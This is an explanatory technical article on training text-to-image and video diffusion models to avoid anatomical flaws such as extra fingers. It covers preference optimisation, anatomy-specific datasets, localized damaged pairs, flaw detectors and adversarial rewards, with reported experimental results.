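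For a diffusion model, there is no practical way to calculate the probability of a finished picture, because the model could have reached it by countless routes. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues published in 2024, gets around this with a mathematical bound that replaces the probabilities with denoising errors. Roughly, if a model is good at predicting the noise that someone has added to a picture, it is likely to produce pictures like it. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) explains the resulting loss, which looks like this in slightly simplified notation:

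$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta\, T\, \omega_t\, \Delta\right)\right], \qquad \Delta = \left(e_\theta^w - e_{\text{ref}}^w\right) - \left(e_\theta^l - e_{\text{ref}}^l\right)$$

- $e_\theta^w$ is the error of the generator in training on the winning picture: its squared error in predicting the added noise, summed over the whole picture.
- $e_{\text{ref}}^w$ is the reference model's error on the same noisy picture. Subtracting it shows whether the generator has become better or worse since training began.
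- $e_\theta^l$ and $e_{\text{ref}}^l$ are the same two errors for the losing picture.
- $\Delta$ is negative when the generator has improved more on the winner than on the loser.
- $T$ is the number of denoising steps, and $\omega_t$ is a weight that depends on how much noise is in the picture.
- $\beta$ controls how far the generator may move from the reference model. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller change is enough to satisfy the loss.

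At the start of training the two models are identical, so $\Delta$ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the reference model's error is 0.10 on both pictures, and after some training the generator's error is 0.09 on the winner and 0.11 on the loser. Then $\Delta$ is −0.02. If $\beta T \omega_t$ is 50, the implied reward gap is 1 and the loss is 0.31.

But the loss would also be 0.31 if the generator's error stayed at 0.10 on the winner and rose to 0.12 on the loser. DPO can therefore lower its loss by raising the generator's error on losing pictures without reducing it on winning ones.

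DPO also brings back the problem of small flaws, because its loss measures errors over the whole picture even when a person's choice depends entirely on one finger. Two pictures made from different noise differ almost everywhere, so training changes how the generator draws the wall and the sky along with the finger. The choice of pairs therefore matters a lot, and Li, Shi and colleagues compared four ways to build them in a controlled test. *Boost Your Human Image Generation Model via Direct Preference Optimization* (Na, Kim and Lee, 2024) used real photographs as the winners, because a generator that learns only from generated winners inherits their limited realism.

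### What the early raters were choosing

Three large collections of people's choices between images appeared within a few months of each other in 2023. Two were made partly in response to bad anatomy in generated images, but none of the three asked people to judge anatomy alone.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score*, wanted to fix "awkward combinations of limbs" in Stable Diffusion's pictures. They collected 25,205 choices from a Discord chat server where people were already using the model. Users had made each choice for their own purposes, by picking one picture, usually out of four, for the software to refine.

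The team trained a scorer called HPS on these choices and used it to label new pictures as good or bad. They then trained Stable Diffusion on both kinds, adding "Weird image." to the start of the bad ones' captions so they could later steer the model away from whatever it associated with that phrase. Five participants compared the retrained model with the original on 100 prompts. In 72% of the comparisons, most of them preferred the retrained model's picture. But they were judging how well each picture met the prompt writer's intention, so the only evidence that retraining reduced unnatural limbs is a set of example pictures.

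HPS probably couldn't detect many small defects, because the team first shrank every picture to 224 pixels on its longer side. In a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel picture, this would reduce the median defect box from Li, Gao and colleagues' test set to roughly 8 by 8 pixels.

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a website where users typed a prompt, saw two pictures and chose the one they preferred, or declared a tie. They collected more than half a million examples and trained a model, PickScore, to predict the choices. PickScore scored 70.5% on new pairs, where random answers would have scored 56.8% because of the way the test counted ties. The researchers' friends and colleagues scored 68.0%. They didn't know what the user had in mind, which evidently makes general preferences hard to guess.

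Xu and colleagues paid more attention to bodies, telling annotators that Spider-Man should have two legs and a unicorn one horn. Annotators rated each picture on how well it matched the prompt, how realistic and attractive it was, and whether it was harmful. They also ticked boxes for specific problems, then ranked the four to nine pictures made from the same prompt. They found body problems in about 21% of pictures. The next most common problem, accidental repetition, affected about 3%.

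But the team trained its reward model only on the 136,892 pairs from the rankings, which combined all the criteria. The annotators had marked which pictures had bad bodies, but the team didn't use those marks directly to train the model.

Anatomy influences people's overall choices. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) had more than 40 people compare pairs of pictures on six qualities and then overall. Judgments of anatomy correlated strongly with overall judgments, as did judgments of every other quality except whether the picture contained the requested objects. Some of this correlation may arise because the same person made all seven judgments on a pair, and someone who likes a picture may rate everything about it more generously.

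A general preference dataset contains some information about anatomy, mixed with a lot about beauty and style. A scorer trained on it may well rate a striking picture with a bad hand above a dull one with a good hand. Researchers still use these datasets. *FestDPO* (2026) uses the second version of Pick-a-Pic, which has 851,293 pairs of pictures made by models from 2023 or earlier, and a successor to HPS's dataset, which has about 798,000 choices.

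### Asking about anatomy alone

Käs, Schönherr and Leibe, in *We Still See Broken Limbs*, asked raters a much narrower question. They collected 10,002 comparisons in a dataset called BACON, and told the ten annotators to ignore beauty and how well the picture matched the prompt. The annotators judged only human anatomy: the number of limbs, their proportions, the joints and the structure of the whole body.

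The pictures came from SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev and versions of Stable Diffusion guided by extra inputs such as depth. The researchers took 1,362 prompts from two existing collections and had ChatGPT write another 1,500 about unusual poses, complicated activities and groups of people. For part of the dataset, people also sorted pictures into four levels of anatomical error.

The annotators expressed no preference in 33% of cases, which leaves about 6,700 pairs with a winner, less than 1% of the number of pairs in the current Pick-a-Pic. In some of the pairs without a winner, both images were presumably fine, and in others they were equally broken, but the label doesn't distinguish the two.

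The comparisons showed that a pose detector's confidence, a common stand-in for anatomical correctness, predicted people's choices poorly. The supplement to *We Still See Broken Limbs* reports tests of three families of detector with many settings. The best combination matched people's choices 59.0% of the time and the worst 49.9%, while chance would give 50%. One likely reason is that these detectors look for a fixed list of joints, so a detector can find both elbows with high confidence and miss a third arm.

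The researchers then trained their own scorers on the comparisons, building on a pose detector called ViTPose. These did better than the confidence measures. Across eight ways of producing pictures, including plain SDXL, the larger scorer's average score closely tracked how often people preferred each method's pictures to SDXL's (a correlation of 0.94). This is encouraging, but the correlation is based on only eight averages, and one of the eight methods used that same scorer to select its pictures. It also doesn't show how often the scorer is right about a single pair.

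Käs and colleagues used the comparisons in all three ways described above. They selected the best of ten SDXL pictures with various scorers, trained SDXL against a learned scorer with AlignProp, and trained it directly on the pairs with Diffusion-DPO. When they combined Diffusion-DPO with best-of-10 selection, 4.1% of pictures had severe anatomical errors. FLUX.1-dev, which is more than four times as large as SDXL, had a higher rate, although choosing the best of ten pictures would presumably lower its rate too.

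This is good evidence that people's choices can teach a system to avoid a flaw that nobody has defined, as long as they are judging that flaw. But the 4.1% covers only severe errors, so it isn't comparable with the 97.5% for SDXL above, which counts any anatomical error on a different set of prompts. Each method, when used alone, still produced frequent errors on difficult poses, such as a contortionist touching feet to head or a high jumper going over the bar.

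### How much was selection and how much was training?

Selection and training each reduced large errors when Käs and colleagues used them separately, but the 4.1% comes from using both, so it shows little about what the generator learned. The trained generator's own rate of severe errors could be anywhere from 4.1% to about 73%. It would be 4.1% if the scorer chose among the ten pictures no better than chance. It would be about 73% if the scorer always found a picture without a severe error when there was one, because all ten pictures would then have severe errors 4.1% of the time.

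Xu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in 2023, though for general preferences rather than anatomy. They used each of three scorers both to select the best of 64 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and to train the same model with ReFL. People then compared the results with ordinary pictures from the original model.

| Scorer | Best of 64 preferred to the original | ReFL-trained model preferred to the original |
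| --- | --- | --- |
| HPS | 67% | 53% |
| PickScore | 72% | 57% |
| ImageReward | 73% | 58% |

Selecting from generated images worked much better than training the model with ReFL, with every scorer. But selection required generating 64 images for each one it delivered, while the trained model generated only one. ReFL was also an early method, so better training may narrow the gap.

The two methods also make each other more effective. Suppose training reduces a generator's error rate from 97.5% to 80%. Someone who looks at one picture at a time would hardly notice. But if a perfect judge chose from ten attempts per prompt, the share of prompts with no good picture would fall from 78% to 11%. Most of the benefit appears only when selection and training are combined, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

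## Does it help to show the generator where the flaw is?

Two pictures made from different noise differ in many ways, such as the hands and the lighting, and a person's choice between them doesn't show which difference decided it. Training still has to attribute the choice to the right difference, which machine-learning researchers call a credit assignment problem.

With enough pairs, many irrelevant differences should average out, since good hands also appear in badly lit images. But some differences are correlated with the flaw. *DenseDPO* describes a case from video, where clips with little motion often contain fewer artifacts, so people comparing two independent clips tend to prefer the one with less motion. Collecting more comparisons won't fix this, because they will show the same preference, and a generator trained on them may learn to avoid artifacts by generating very little motion.

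A measurement on still images suggests how much information about flaws gets lost. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, had people rate pictures for plausibility, meaning freedom from artifacts. These ratings had a correlation of about 0.01 with the scores from PickScore, which Kirstain's group had trained on general choices. The correlation was 0.13 for beauty and 0.35 for how well the picture matched its prompt. The test was a little unfair because it pooled many prompts, while PickScore learned to compare pictures made from the same prompt, but that handicap applied to all three qualities.

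### Marking the spot

Liang's group had three annotators click on the places that looked wrong in each of about 18,000 pictures from Pick-a-Pic. Each click marked a disk with a radius of one twentieth of the picture's height, or about 0.8% of the area of a square picture. The team averaged the three annotators' disks into a heatmap, which is brightest where all three had clicked. The annotators also rated each picture from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including plausibility. Of the 995 test pictures, only 69 had no marked artifact.

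The researchers trained a model to predict the clicks and scores for new pictures. Its plausibility scores correlated with the annotators' at 0.69, and its heatmaps at 0.56 on pictures that had artifacts. *ImageDoctor* (2025) presents a newer model trained on the same data.

Liang's group had a generator called Muse make eight pictures for each of 12,564 prompts. They kept the best picture for a prompt if its predicted plausibility was high enough, then trained Muse further on the pictures they kept. Six people compared pictures from the new and old versions of Muse on 100 other prompts, and found the new ones more plausible in 52% of cases and less plausible in 17%. The model that predicted plausibility had learned from annotated pictures made by versions of Stable Diffusion, which works differently from Muse, so what it had learned carried over to another type of generator.

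However, that training used only the scores. The team used the heatmaps to repair individual pictures, by having Muse redraw the marked area, and left training with them to future work.

Xing, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Focus-N-Fix*, brought the heatmaps into training. For each prompt, the original generator makes a picture $\hat{I}_0$ and the model from Liang's group marks its flawed regions. The generator in training then makes its own version $\hat{I}$ from the same prompt $c$ and the same noise. Engineers adjust its weights to raise this quantity:

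$$r(\hat{I}, c) - \beta\, \lVert (1 - M) \odot (\hat{I}_0 - \hat{I}) \rVert$$

Here $r$ is the predicted plausibility score, and $M$ is 1 inside the flawed regions and 0 elsewhere. The $\odot$ multiplies point by point, so the second term measures how much the picture has changed outside those regions, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the term penalizes those changes. This term lowers the total if the generator redraws the wall, but not if it redraws the hand. The generator needs no heatmap after training.

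The researchers tested this on 100 prompts for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 had produced obvious artifacts. Eleven people compared each new picture with the original.

| Training | Artifacts improved | Artifacts worsened | Match to prompt worsened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score only | 54% | 23% | 23% |
| Score and region penalty | 56% | 7% | 7% |

Marking the region hardly raised the number of pictures that improved. It mainly prevented damage. Without the penalty, the generator sometimes got a higher score by drawing a substantially different picture, as when it changed the shape of a drill and added hands. The test may have overstated how well the generator did without the penalty, because the original pictures were all bad and a completely new one would often have been better by luck.

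### Pairs that differ in one place

Researchers can also avoid the credit problem by building pairs of images that differ almost only in the flaw. Reddy, Malhi and colleagues (2026), in *Di3PO*, tried this on lettering. They asked Google's Imagen 3 to draw two panels side by side with the same background, one containing a word, such as "TASTE", and the other a misspelling of it, such as "TASTN". They then cut the picture in half. An automated check removed pairs whose backgrounds didn't match.

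Such pairs should help because the DPO loss subtracts the generator's errors on the losing picture from its errors on the winning one. Engineers usually add the same noise to both pictures, so the errors nearly cancel wherever the pictures are identical. Most of the remaining difference comes from the letters, even though nobody has marked them.

Reddy and colleagues trained SDXL on 300 of these pairs, which lowered its word error rate from 0.72 to 0.65. Training on pairs whose backgrounds varied raised the rate slightly, to 0.74, and training only on the correctly spelled pictures left it at 0.72. The improvement is modest, and spelling is an easy case because a program can check it against the prompt, while no such program exists for hands.

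Li, Shi and colleagues applied the idea to human bodies with a method called ASAP (Alignment via Synthetic Anatomical Preferences). They extracted a skeleton of joint positions from each picture in a set of existing pictures of people. A version of FLUX then drew a new person in the same pose from a detailed caption. Annotators threw out every result with implausible anatomy, and the rest became the winners.

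The researchers made each loser by damaging a winner. In some cases, a program outlined a part such as a hand, and another model redrew it following an instruction that described an anatomical error. In others, they changed the skeleton's joints or the connections between them and regenerated the picture with the same caption. This produced about 25,000 pairs.

Eleven annotators then checked that the good picture was good, that the damage was easy to see and that the rest of the picture was unchanged. Only 10,652 pairs passed, and these make up the Human Anatomical Preference dataset (HAP). On a standard measure of similarity, where 1 means identical, the paired pictures score 0.98 outside the damaged region and 0.53 inside it.

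So the annotators confirm that one picture is right and the other is broken, instead of choosing between two pictures with many differences. The researchers already know where the flaw is.

The team compared four ways of building pairs, using the same prompts, the same number of pairs and plain DPO each time. They measured errors on HAF-Bench, the set of 500 difficult prompts used for the FLUX.1-dev and SDXL failure rates quoted earlier. It has 100 prompts each for basic anatomy, gestures, body parts that touch each other, contact with objects, and full-body poses. Gemini-3-Pro judged the pictures, and the table gives the share it marked as failures.

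| How the pairs were built | FLUX.1-dev | SDXL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 0.417 | 0.873 |
| Two independent pictures, ranked | 0.415 | 0.823 |
| Best and worst of a larger group | 0.371 | 0.804 |
| Real photograph and damaged copy | 0.356 | 0.783 |
| Generated picture and damaged copy | 0.293 | 0.775 |

On FLUX.1-dev, training on ordinary ranked pairs removed almost no errors, while training on the same number of damaged pairs removed about 30% of them. Damaged pairs also worked better on SDXL, but the differences were much smaller.

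A reward score, not people, ranked the pictures in the table's second and third rows, so those results don't show that people's choices work poorly. If that scorer was as poor at judging plausibility as PickScore seems to be, its pairs would have taught the generator little about anatomy even without a credit problem. A fair comparison would use independent pictures ranked by people who looked only at anatomy, like those Käs and colleagues collected, but the experiment didn't include any.

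Damaged photographs worked less well than damaged generated pictures. Li, Shi and colleagues suggest that training data should resemble the generator's own output. Credit assignment may also be harder with photographs. A generated hand in a real photograph probably differs from its surroundings in grain and sharpness, so the original and damaged versions differ in texture as well as anatomy.

The damaged pictures were important. When the researchers trained FLUX.1-dev on only the good pictures, the error rate fell just to 0.391. With FairHuman, an earlier method that uses no damaged pictures but adds separate training goals for hands and faces, they reached 0.346. Giving hands more weight therefore helps to correct the imbalance in the original training loss, but examples of what to avoid helped more.

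### How much weight, and when to stop

The comparison above used plain DPO, which doesn't use the record of where the damage is. The full version of ASAP multiplies the squared error at each point by $1 + \alpha M$, where $M$ is 1 in the damaged region and 0 elsewhere. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 10, so errors in the region count eleven times as much. If a hand fills 1% of the picture and errors are evenly spread, its share of the loss rises from 1% to 10% (11 parts in 110). A flaw that covers 0.12% of the picture, like the median defect box cited earlier, would supply only 1.3% of the loss.

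The second change deals with a side effect of plain DPO on the damaged pairs, which reduced anatomical errors but made the pictures worse in general. The score from HPSv3, a successor to the HPS scorer that predicts which pictures people like, dropped from 10.31 to 9.68. Li, Shi and colleagues attribute this to the DPO loss, which always falls when the gap between winner and loser grows, so training keeps pushing them apart after the hand is fixed. Because the loss counts only the gap, it can also fall while the generator gets worse at both pictures, as long as it gets worse faster at the damaged one. That could easily hurt ordinary images too.

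ASAP therefore gives the gap a target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[(\delta - \tau)^2\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is how much more the generator has improved on the winner than on the loser, with the region weight included, and $\tau$ is the target for $\delta$, which the team set to 0.01 for FLUX.1-dev. At the start $\delta$ is 0, so training raises it. The loss is zero when $\delta$ reaches 0.01. At 0.02 the loss is as large as it was at the start, so training lowers $\delta$.

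The researchers tested each change separately on FLUX.1-dev.

| Training on the damaged pairs | Error rate | HPSv3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.417 | 10.31 |
| Plain DPO | 0.293 | 9.68 |
| With region weight | 0.283 | 9.72 |
| With target gap | 0.337 | 10.36 |
| With both | 0.289 | 10.36 |

Using the region weight alone made a difference of only 0.01, which could be chance given 500 prompts and five pictures for each. A small effect makes sense if most of the errors outside the region already cancel. Adding the target gap recovered general quality but reduced the anatomical improvement by over a third, and adding the weight as well restored the full improvement. Perhaps the weight matters more when the total gap is limited, because it increases the hand's share of that gap.

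Setting the target $\tau$ to 0.001 or less left too many errors, while setting it to 0.1 or more lowered HPSv3 without removing many further errors. The team also tried to improve plain DPO by stopping early or by keeping the generator closer to the original. Both changes protected quality but left more anatomical errors.

### The errors that remain

After the full treatment, the judge still failed 28.9% of FLUX.1-dev's pictures and 76.4% of SDXL's. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 4.1% that Käs and colleagues reported for SDXL, because the two studies measured different things.

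First, the prompts differ. HAF-Bench consists entirely of prompts meant to test anatomy, while nearly half of the prompts Käs's group used came from existing collections. On 1,250 prompts from outside HAF-Bench, ASAP reduced FLUX.1-dev's error rate from 22.3% to 17.6%, a lower rate and a smaller proportional improvement than on HAF-Bench.

The definitions of an error differ too. The 4.1% counts only severe errors, and Käs's group doesn't mention fingers when describing its raters' task. ASAP's judge was also told to ignore minor faults, but a single extra finger was enough to fail a picture.

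Selection explains another large part of the difference. The 4.1% comes from choosing the best of ten pictures, whereas ASAP's figures cover every picture the generator made. If a perfect judge chose from ten of the ASAP-trained SDXL's pictures for each prompt, and errors occurred independently from picture to picture, only 6.8% of prompts would be left without a good one. Actual selection would do worse, but the example shows how generators of similar ability could have rates of 76% and 4%.

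The judge adds some uncertainty. Gemini-3-Pro agreed with people in 82% of cases, and in a small pilot by Käs and colleagues another model, GPT-5, often passed severely deformed bodies. Li, Shi and colleagues also had people judge the pictures from before and after training. These raters found that the error rate fell from 45.2% to 26.8% on FLUX.1-dev and from 97.5% to 85.7% on SDXL, which still got most of these pictures wrong. The researchers found that when the original generator makes a complete mess of a body part, the trained one often separates some of the fused fingers without producing a correct hand.

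### Choosing what to damage

Someone has to decide what kind of damage to make. To ask for a sixth finger, a person must have thought of sixth fingers, though they don't need a rule for correct hands. The damaged pictures therefore won't include flaws that nobody has noticed yet. Li, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that theirs don't cover every anatomical failure.

In *Mind the Generative Details*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the generator to produce the flaws. Their method, LocalDPO, starts with real video clips and outlines random blob-shaped regions that move and rotate over time. The generator adds heavy noise inside each region and then fills it in again, leaving the rest of the clip unchanged. The original clip is the winner and the altered one is the loser. Nobody has to name a flaw or compare two clips, because the method assumes that the generator's version is always worse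 than the real footage. That assumption is usually safe, though a regenerated patch of blue sky may look as good as the original.

The main loss counts errors only inside the region and divides by the region's size, so small regions still count. The team combined it with ordinary DPO and some ordinary training on the real clips, to keep the generator from overfitting to local details. They used 63,000 clips. In a study with 20 participants and 50 prompts, people preferred LocalDPO's videos to those from ordinary DPO or from training on real clips alone, with an average win rate of 89%.

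In this case, training improved image quality only with the region loss. On an automated measure, the generator CogVideoX-2B scored 0.659 before training, 0.651 after training without the region loss and 0.708 with it. ASAP got most of its benefit from the damaged pairs alone. One possible reason for the difference is that annotators had checked that ASAP's damage was obvious, while some of LocalDPO's random damage may be too slight for the generator to learn much from unless the loss concentrates on it. The two studies also measured different outcomes, since Huang's group scored general quality and didn't count malformed bodies. After LocalDPO training, CogVideoX-2B's score for quality of motion fell from 0.77 to 0.72.

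Other video researchers have also adopted matched pairs. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey of post-training, describes DF-DPO, which pairs real videos with copies that contain deliberate artifacts. It also describes DenseDPO, which makes both clips in a pair by adding noise to one real video and then removing the noise. The two clips share the same motion, so neither has the advantage of being slower. People then judge which clip is better segment by segment.

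All of these methods require the flaw to be in a particular part of the picture. Bad grain like that in ChatGPT Images 2.5 and a style that looks computer-generated both affect the whole picture. Xing and colleagues suggest handling such qualities by marking the entire picture as the region to change, but this removes the penalty and reduces their method to ordinary training on a score.

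## Can a classifier trained on flawed images do the job?

People can judge only so many pictures, but a classifier that has learned to recognize flaws can check every picture a generator makes during training. The oldest such classifier needed no labelled flaws. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a picture. The discriminator receives a generated or real picture and estimates the probability that it is real.

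Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, give the objective that the two networks share:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D_\phi(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D_\phi(G_\theta(z))\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a real picture, $z$ is a set of random numbers, $G_\theta(z)$ is the picture the generator makes from them, and $D_\phi$ is the discriminator's estimate. Engineers adjust the discriminator to raise the total and the generator to lower it. If the discriminator gives real pictures 0.9 and generated ones 0.1, the total is −0.21. If it can't tell them apart and gives everything 0.5, the total falls to −1.39.

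The best possible discriminator would give each picture the score

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

where the two $p$ terms are how often such a picture occurs among real and generated pictures. A kind of picture that is three times as common among generated ones gets 0.25. Six-fingered hands are very rare in photographs, so a generator that often drew them would get scores near zero for those pictures, however few pixels the extra finger covered. An ordinary diffusion loss has neither of these advantages, because it never judges a finished picture and it counts errors by area.

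StyleGAN, which researchers at the chip company Nvidia published in 2018, learned to generate faces this way from 70,000 photographs, without anyone labelling flaws or defining a face. Its successor, StyleGAN2, made the faces that people in Nightingale and Farid's experiment could not tell from real ones.

The narrow subject helped a lot. Software had cropped and rotated every photograph so that the eyes and mouth were in roughly the same place, and the discriminator was trained on tens of thousands of examples of that one arrangement. The rest of the picture was less reliable. Earrings often didn't match, probably because they vary so much and hair often hides one of them. Backgrounds came out smeared, since almost anything can be behind a face. A hand near the chin could come out as a lump of flesh, because few of the photographs included hands. A generator that has to draw whatever users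 request has the same difficulty across the whole picture.

GANs are also hard to train, because if one network gets far ahead, the other stops learning much. Diffusion models have largely replaced them.

### Detectors trained on labelled flaws

A discriminator learns whatever differences separate real pictures from generated ones. To build a classifier that detects flaws specifically, researchers have to train it on examples of flaws, and four projects have done so on a large scale.

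*HumanRefiner* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) introduced AbHuman, a dataset of pictures from SDXL in which annotators drew boxes around normal and malformed body parts. *Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) introduced the Human Artifact Dataset (HAD), with pictures from SDXL, Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. Its annotators boxed malformed parts and also marked whole figures that had missing or extra parts. *MagicMirror* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) included animals and objects, and its annotators named the kinds of flaw in each picture instead of drawing boxes.

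In *HandEval*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2025) created their training data without manual labelling. They ran a hand-repair program on real photographs of hands, using settings that made the hands worse. A low setting distorted the hand's shape but kept the skin realistic, while a high one kept the shape but made the skin look unrealistic.

| Dataset | Pictures | How well the detector worked | Effect on a generator |
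| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AbHuman | 56,000 | AP50 of 0.43 | SDXL's average flaw score fell from 0.66 to 0.61 |
| HAD | 37,554 | AP50 of 0.43 for malformed parts, 0.24 for missing or extra ones | People saw fewer flaws from the trained SDXL in 55% of pairs, and from the original in 39% |
| MagicMirror | 343,269 | Found 64% of flawed pictures; 78% of those it flagged were flawed | Not tried |
| HandEval | 24,066 pairs | Correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings | People chose the trained SDXL's hands in 57% of comparisons between three versions |

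AP50 combines how many flaws a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right, and a perfect score is 1. A box counts as right if its overlap with the annotator's box is at least half the area that the two cover together. The two scores of 0.43 aren't comparable, because AbHuman's detector also had to find normal parts. Within HAD, scores range from 0.75 for hands, which had by far the most examples, to 0.28 for legs.

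None of these detectors comes close to human performance on obvious flaws. Based on its published figures, MagicMirror's detector missed 36% of flawed pictures and wrongly flagged about 18% of clean ones. It did best on human bodies, where 90% of its reports were right, and worst on objects, where only 34% were. There are a great many kinds of object, and a detector has to learn what each should look like.

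Classifiers trained on flawed images still do much better than general preference scorers. In the HAD comparison, ImageReward and a later version of HPS did slightly worse than chance at ranking flawed and clean pictures. On HandEval's test of 100 pictures, each rated by eight experts, PickScore's correlation with the ratings was almost exactly zero.

Older generators got hands wrong so often that a detector can do well in training by flagging every hand. MagicMirror therefore added extra examples of correct hands and balanced the kinds of picture in each training batch. Without the balancing, the detector found 97% of flawed pictures but also flagged about 84% of the clean ones.

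The labels also depend on what annotators notice. MagicMirror instructed its annotators to ignore anything they couldn't identify within three seconds. That suits flaws people recognize at a glance, but it leaves out those that take longer to spot. Among 169,501 pictures with flaws, annotators marked wrong light or shadows in only 258. People judge shadows poorly, so many more pictures probably had wrong light or shadows.

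### What the generators gained

Fang's group and the HAD team trained SDXL in similar ways. They showed it its own pictures with the flaws named in the captions, for example "weird hand". Afterwards the generator could use those words as a negative prompt, which describes what to avoid. At each denoising step it makes one prediction for the user's prompt, $\epsilon_y$, and another for the named flaw, $\epsilon_a$, and combines them:

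$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_a + s\,(\epsilon_y - \epsilon_a)$$

If $s$ is 1, the flaw's name has no effect. A larger $s$ pushes the picture away from whatever the generator associates with that name. Wu and colleagues' phrase "Weird image." worked the same way, but the captions here specify which part is weird.

Fang's group took the flaw names from annotators and measured the gain with a scorer trained on the same dataset, so the drop from 0.66 to 0.61 is weak evidence. The HAD result is stronger evidence. The flaw names came from the detector, using the 30% of its boxes with the highest confidence scores, and fifteen people then compared 200 pairs of pictures from the original and trained generators. Both generators used the same negative prompts, so the difference came from the training. When the team used the flaw names as ordinary prompts, the trained generator produced many more malformed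 bodies, by the detector's count, so it had evidently learned to associate the names with the flaws.

HandEval used its detector's score directly to train the generator. It started from Concept Slider, a method that trains a small add-on to the generator using two opposite phrases, "realistic hand" and "poorly drawn hand". It then added a penalty of $0.1\,(q-5)^2$, where $q$ is the detector's score for the hand, from 1 to 5. People who compared all three versions chose the original SDXL's hands 19% of the time, the plain slider's 24% and the detector-trained version's 57%. The test used only 40 pictures from each version, but the gap is large and people did the judging.

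That result also suggests that the detector learned more than how to recognize traces of the repair program, which had processed every bad hand in the training pairs. If it had learned only those traces instead of bad anatomy, its scores wouldn't have matched people's ratings of pictures from ten different generators, and training on those scores wouldn't have produced hands that people preferred.

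### Correcting the generator through the detector

*DiffDoctor* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the location of each flaw as well as its presence. Its detector scores every pixel from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to belong to a flaw. It covers distorted shapes (such as bad hands and garbled words), extra or missing parts, and watermarks.

The team first trained the detector on about 25,000 pictures from existing datasets, including the one by Liang's group, and it marked nearly every face and limb as flawed. After they added real photographs, which need no labels, it stopped marking real hands but still marked good generated ones. So the team used better generators to make pictures of the subjects it handled poorly, and people labelled 2,000 of the hardest. The improved detector labelled the rest, which brought the total to more than a million pictures.

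Training the generator then repeats four steps:

1. The generator makes a picture from one of 3,000 prompts. No training pictures are needed.
2. The detector produces its map of likely flaws.
3. Engineers calculate how a small change in each pixel would lower the values on that map.
4. They carry the calculation back into the last quarter of the denoising steps, find which changes to the generator's weights would produce those changes in the pixels, and adjust the weights slightly.

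The quantity they reduce is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\, C_{ij}$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the detector's value at a pixel, $M_{ij}$ is 1 if that value is above 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of pixels above 0.1. Dividing by $N$ keeps small flaws from disappearing in the average. Suppose a bad fingertip covers 0.12% of the picture and the detector gives it 0.9. An average over the whole picture would be about 0.001, but the average over the marked pixels is 0.9.

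After training, the detector found flaws in a much smaller share of the pictures that each of the three generators made from 100 new prompts. The team also had 24 people choose between two pictures, one made before training and one after. If people had agreed with the detector, and chosen at random when both pictures were flawed or both were clean, the detector's figures would predict how often they chose the picture made after training.

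| Generator | Flawed before | Flawed after | Predicted choice of trained version | People's actual choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | 83% | 22% | 80% | 64% |
| SDXL | 55% | 28% | 64% | 68% |
| Kolors | 65% | 29% | 68% | 61% |

People confirmed that flaws became less common or less severe, but the detector seems to have overestimated the improvement on FLUX.1. Its figure for FLUX.1 before training also looks suspicious, because it found more flaws in FLUX.1 Schnell's pictures than in SDXL's, while MagicMirror's detector, on other prompts, ranked the two in the opposite order. People rated overall quality about the same before and after training, so the training didn't damage the pictures in general.

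The team also trained the same generators to raise their HPS scores. Flaws, as measured by the detector, barely changed on FLUX.1 and rose from 55% to 81% on SDXL.

The results depend heavily on the quality of the detector. When the team used the early version that marked nearly every face and limb, the generator's pictures turned into blur, because a generator penalized for good and bad hands alike can lower the penalty only by drawing nothing that resembles a hand. Even with the best detector, long training made pictures too smooth, so the team stopped early or mixed in ordinary training on real pictures.

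*ImageDoctor* describes another way to use a map of flaws, as part of the reward in reinforcement learning. Adding the map worked better than using a single score for each picture, which often left small flaws in place. However, the comparison relied on automated scorers.

### A reward that keeps changing

A generator can learn to exploit the errors of a fixed detector, as it can with a reward model. In a GAN, the discriminator keeps training on the generator's latest pictures, so a trick that fools it at one point may later stop working. Mao and colleagues revived this idea for Stable Diffusion 3, a diffusion-type generator.

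The Adv-GRPO method has the generator make 16 pictures for each prompt. A classifier scores them, and training makes the pictures that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Meanwhile, the classifier keeps learning to separate the generator's pictures from a set of reference pictures. The classifier builds on DINOv2, a network that had already learned general visual features, and scores both the whole picture and randomly chosen patches.

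The researchers also applied the idea to PickScore. When the generator's pictures scored higher on average than the references, the researchers took this as a sign that the generator was exploiting PickScore, and retrained PickScore to rank the references higher. Twelve evaluators compared this generator's pictures with those from a generator trained in the ordinary way, on a fixed PickScore. They preferred the new pictures for quality, which included freedom from distortions, in 70% of cases, although both generators scored nearly the same on PickScore.

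With the DINOv2 classifier, the trained generator beat the original on quality, beauty (with a 72% win rate) and match to the prompt. But the reference pictures came from another generator, Qwen-Image. More than half of Qwen-Image's pictures of people failed MagicMirror's automated test, so a generator that learned to match them perfectly would still draw many flawed bodies.

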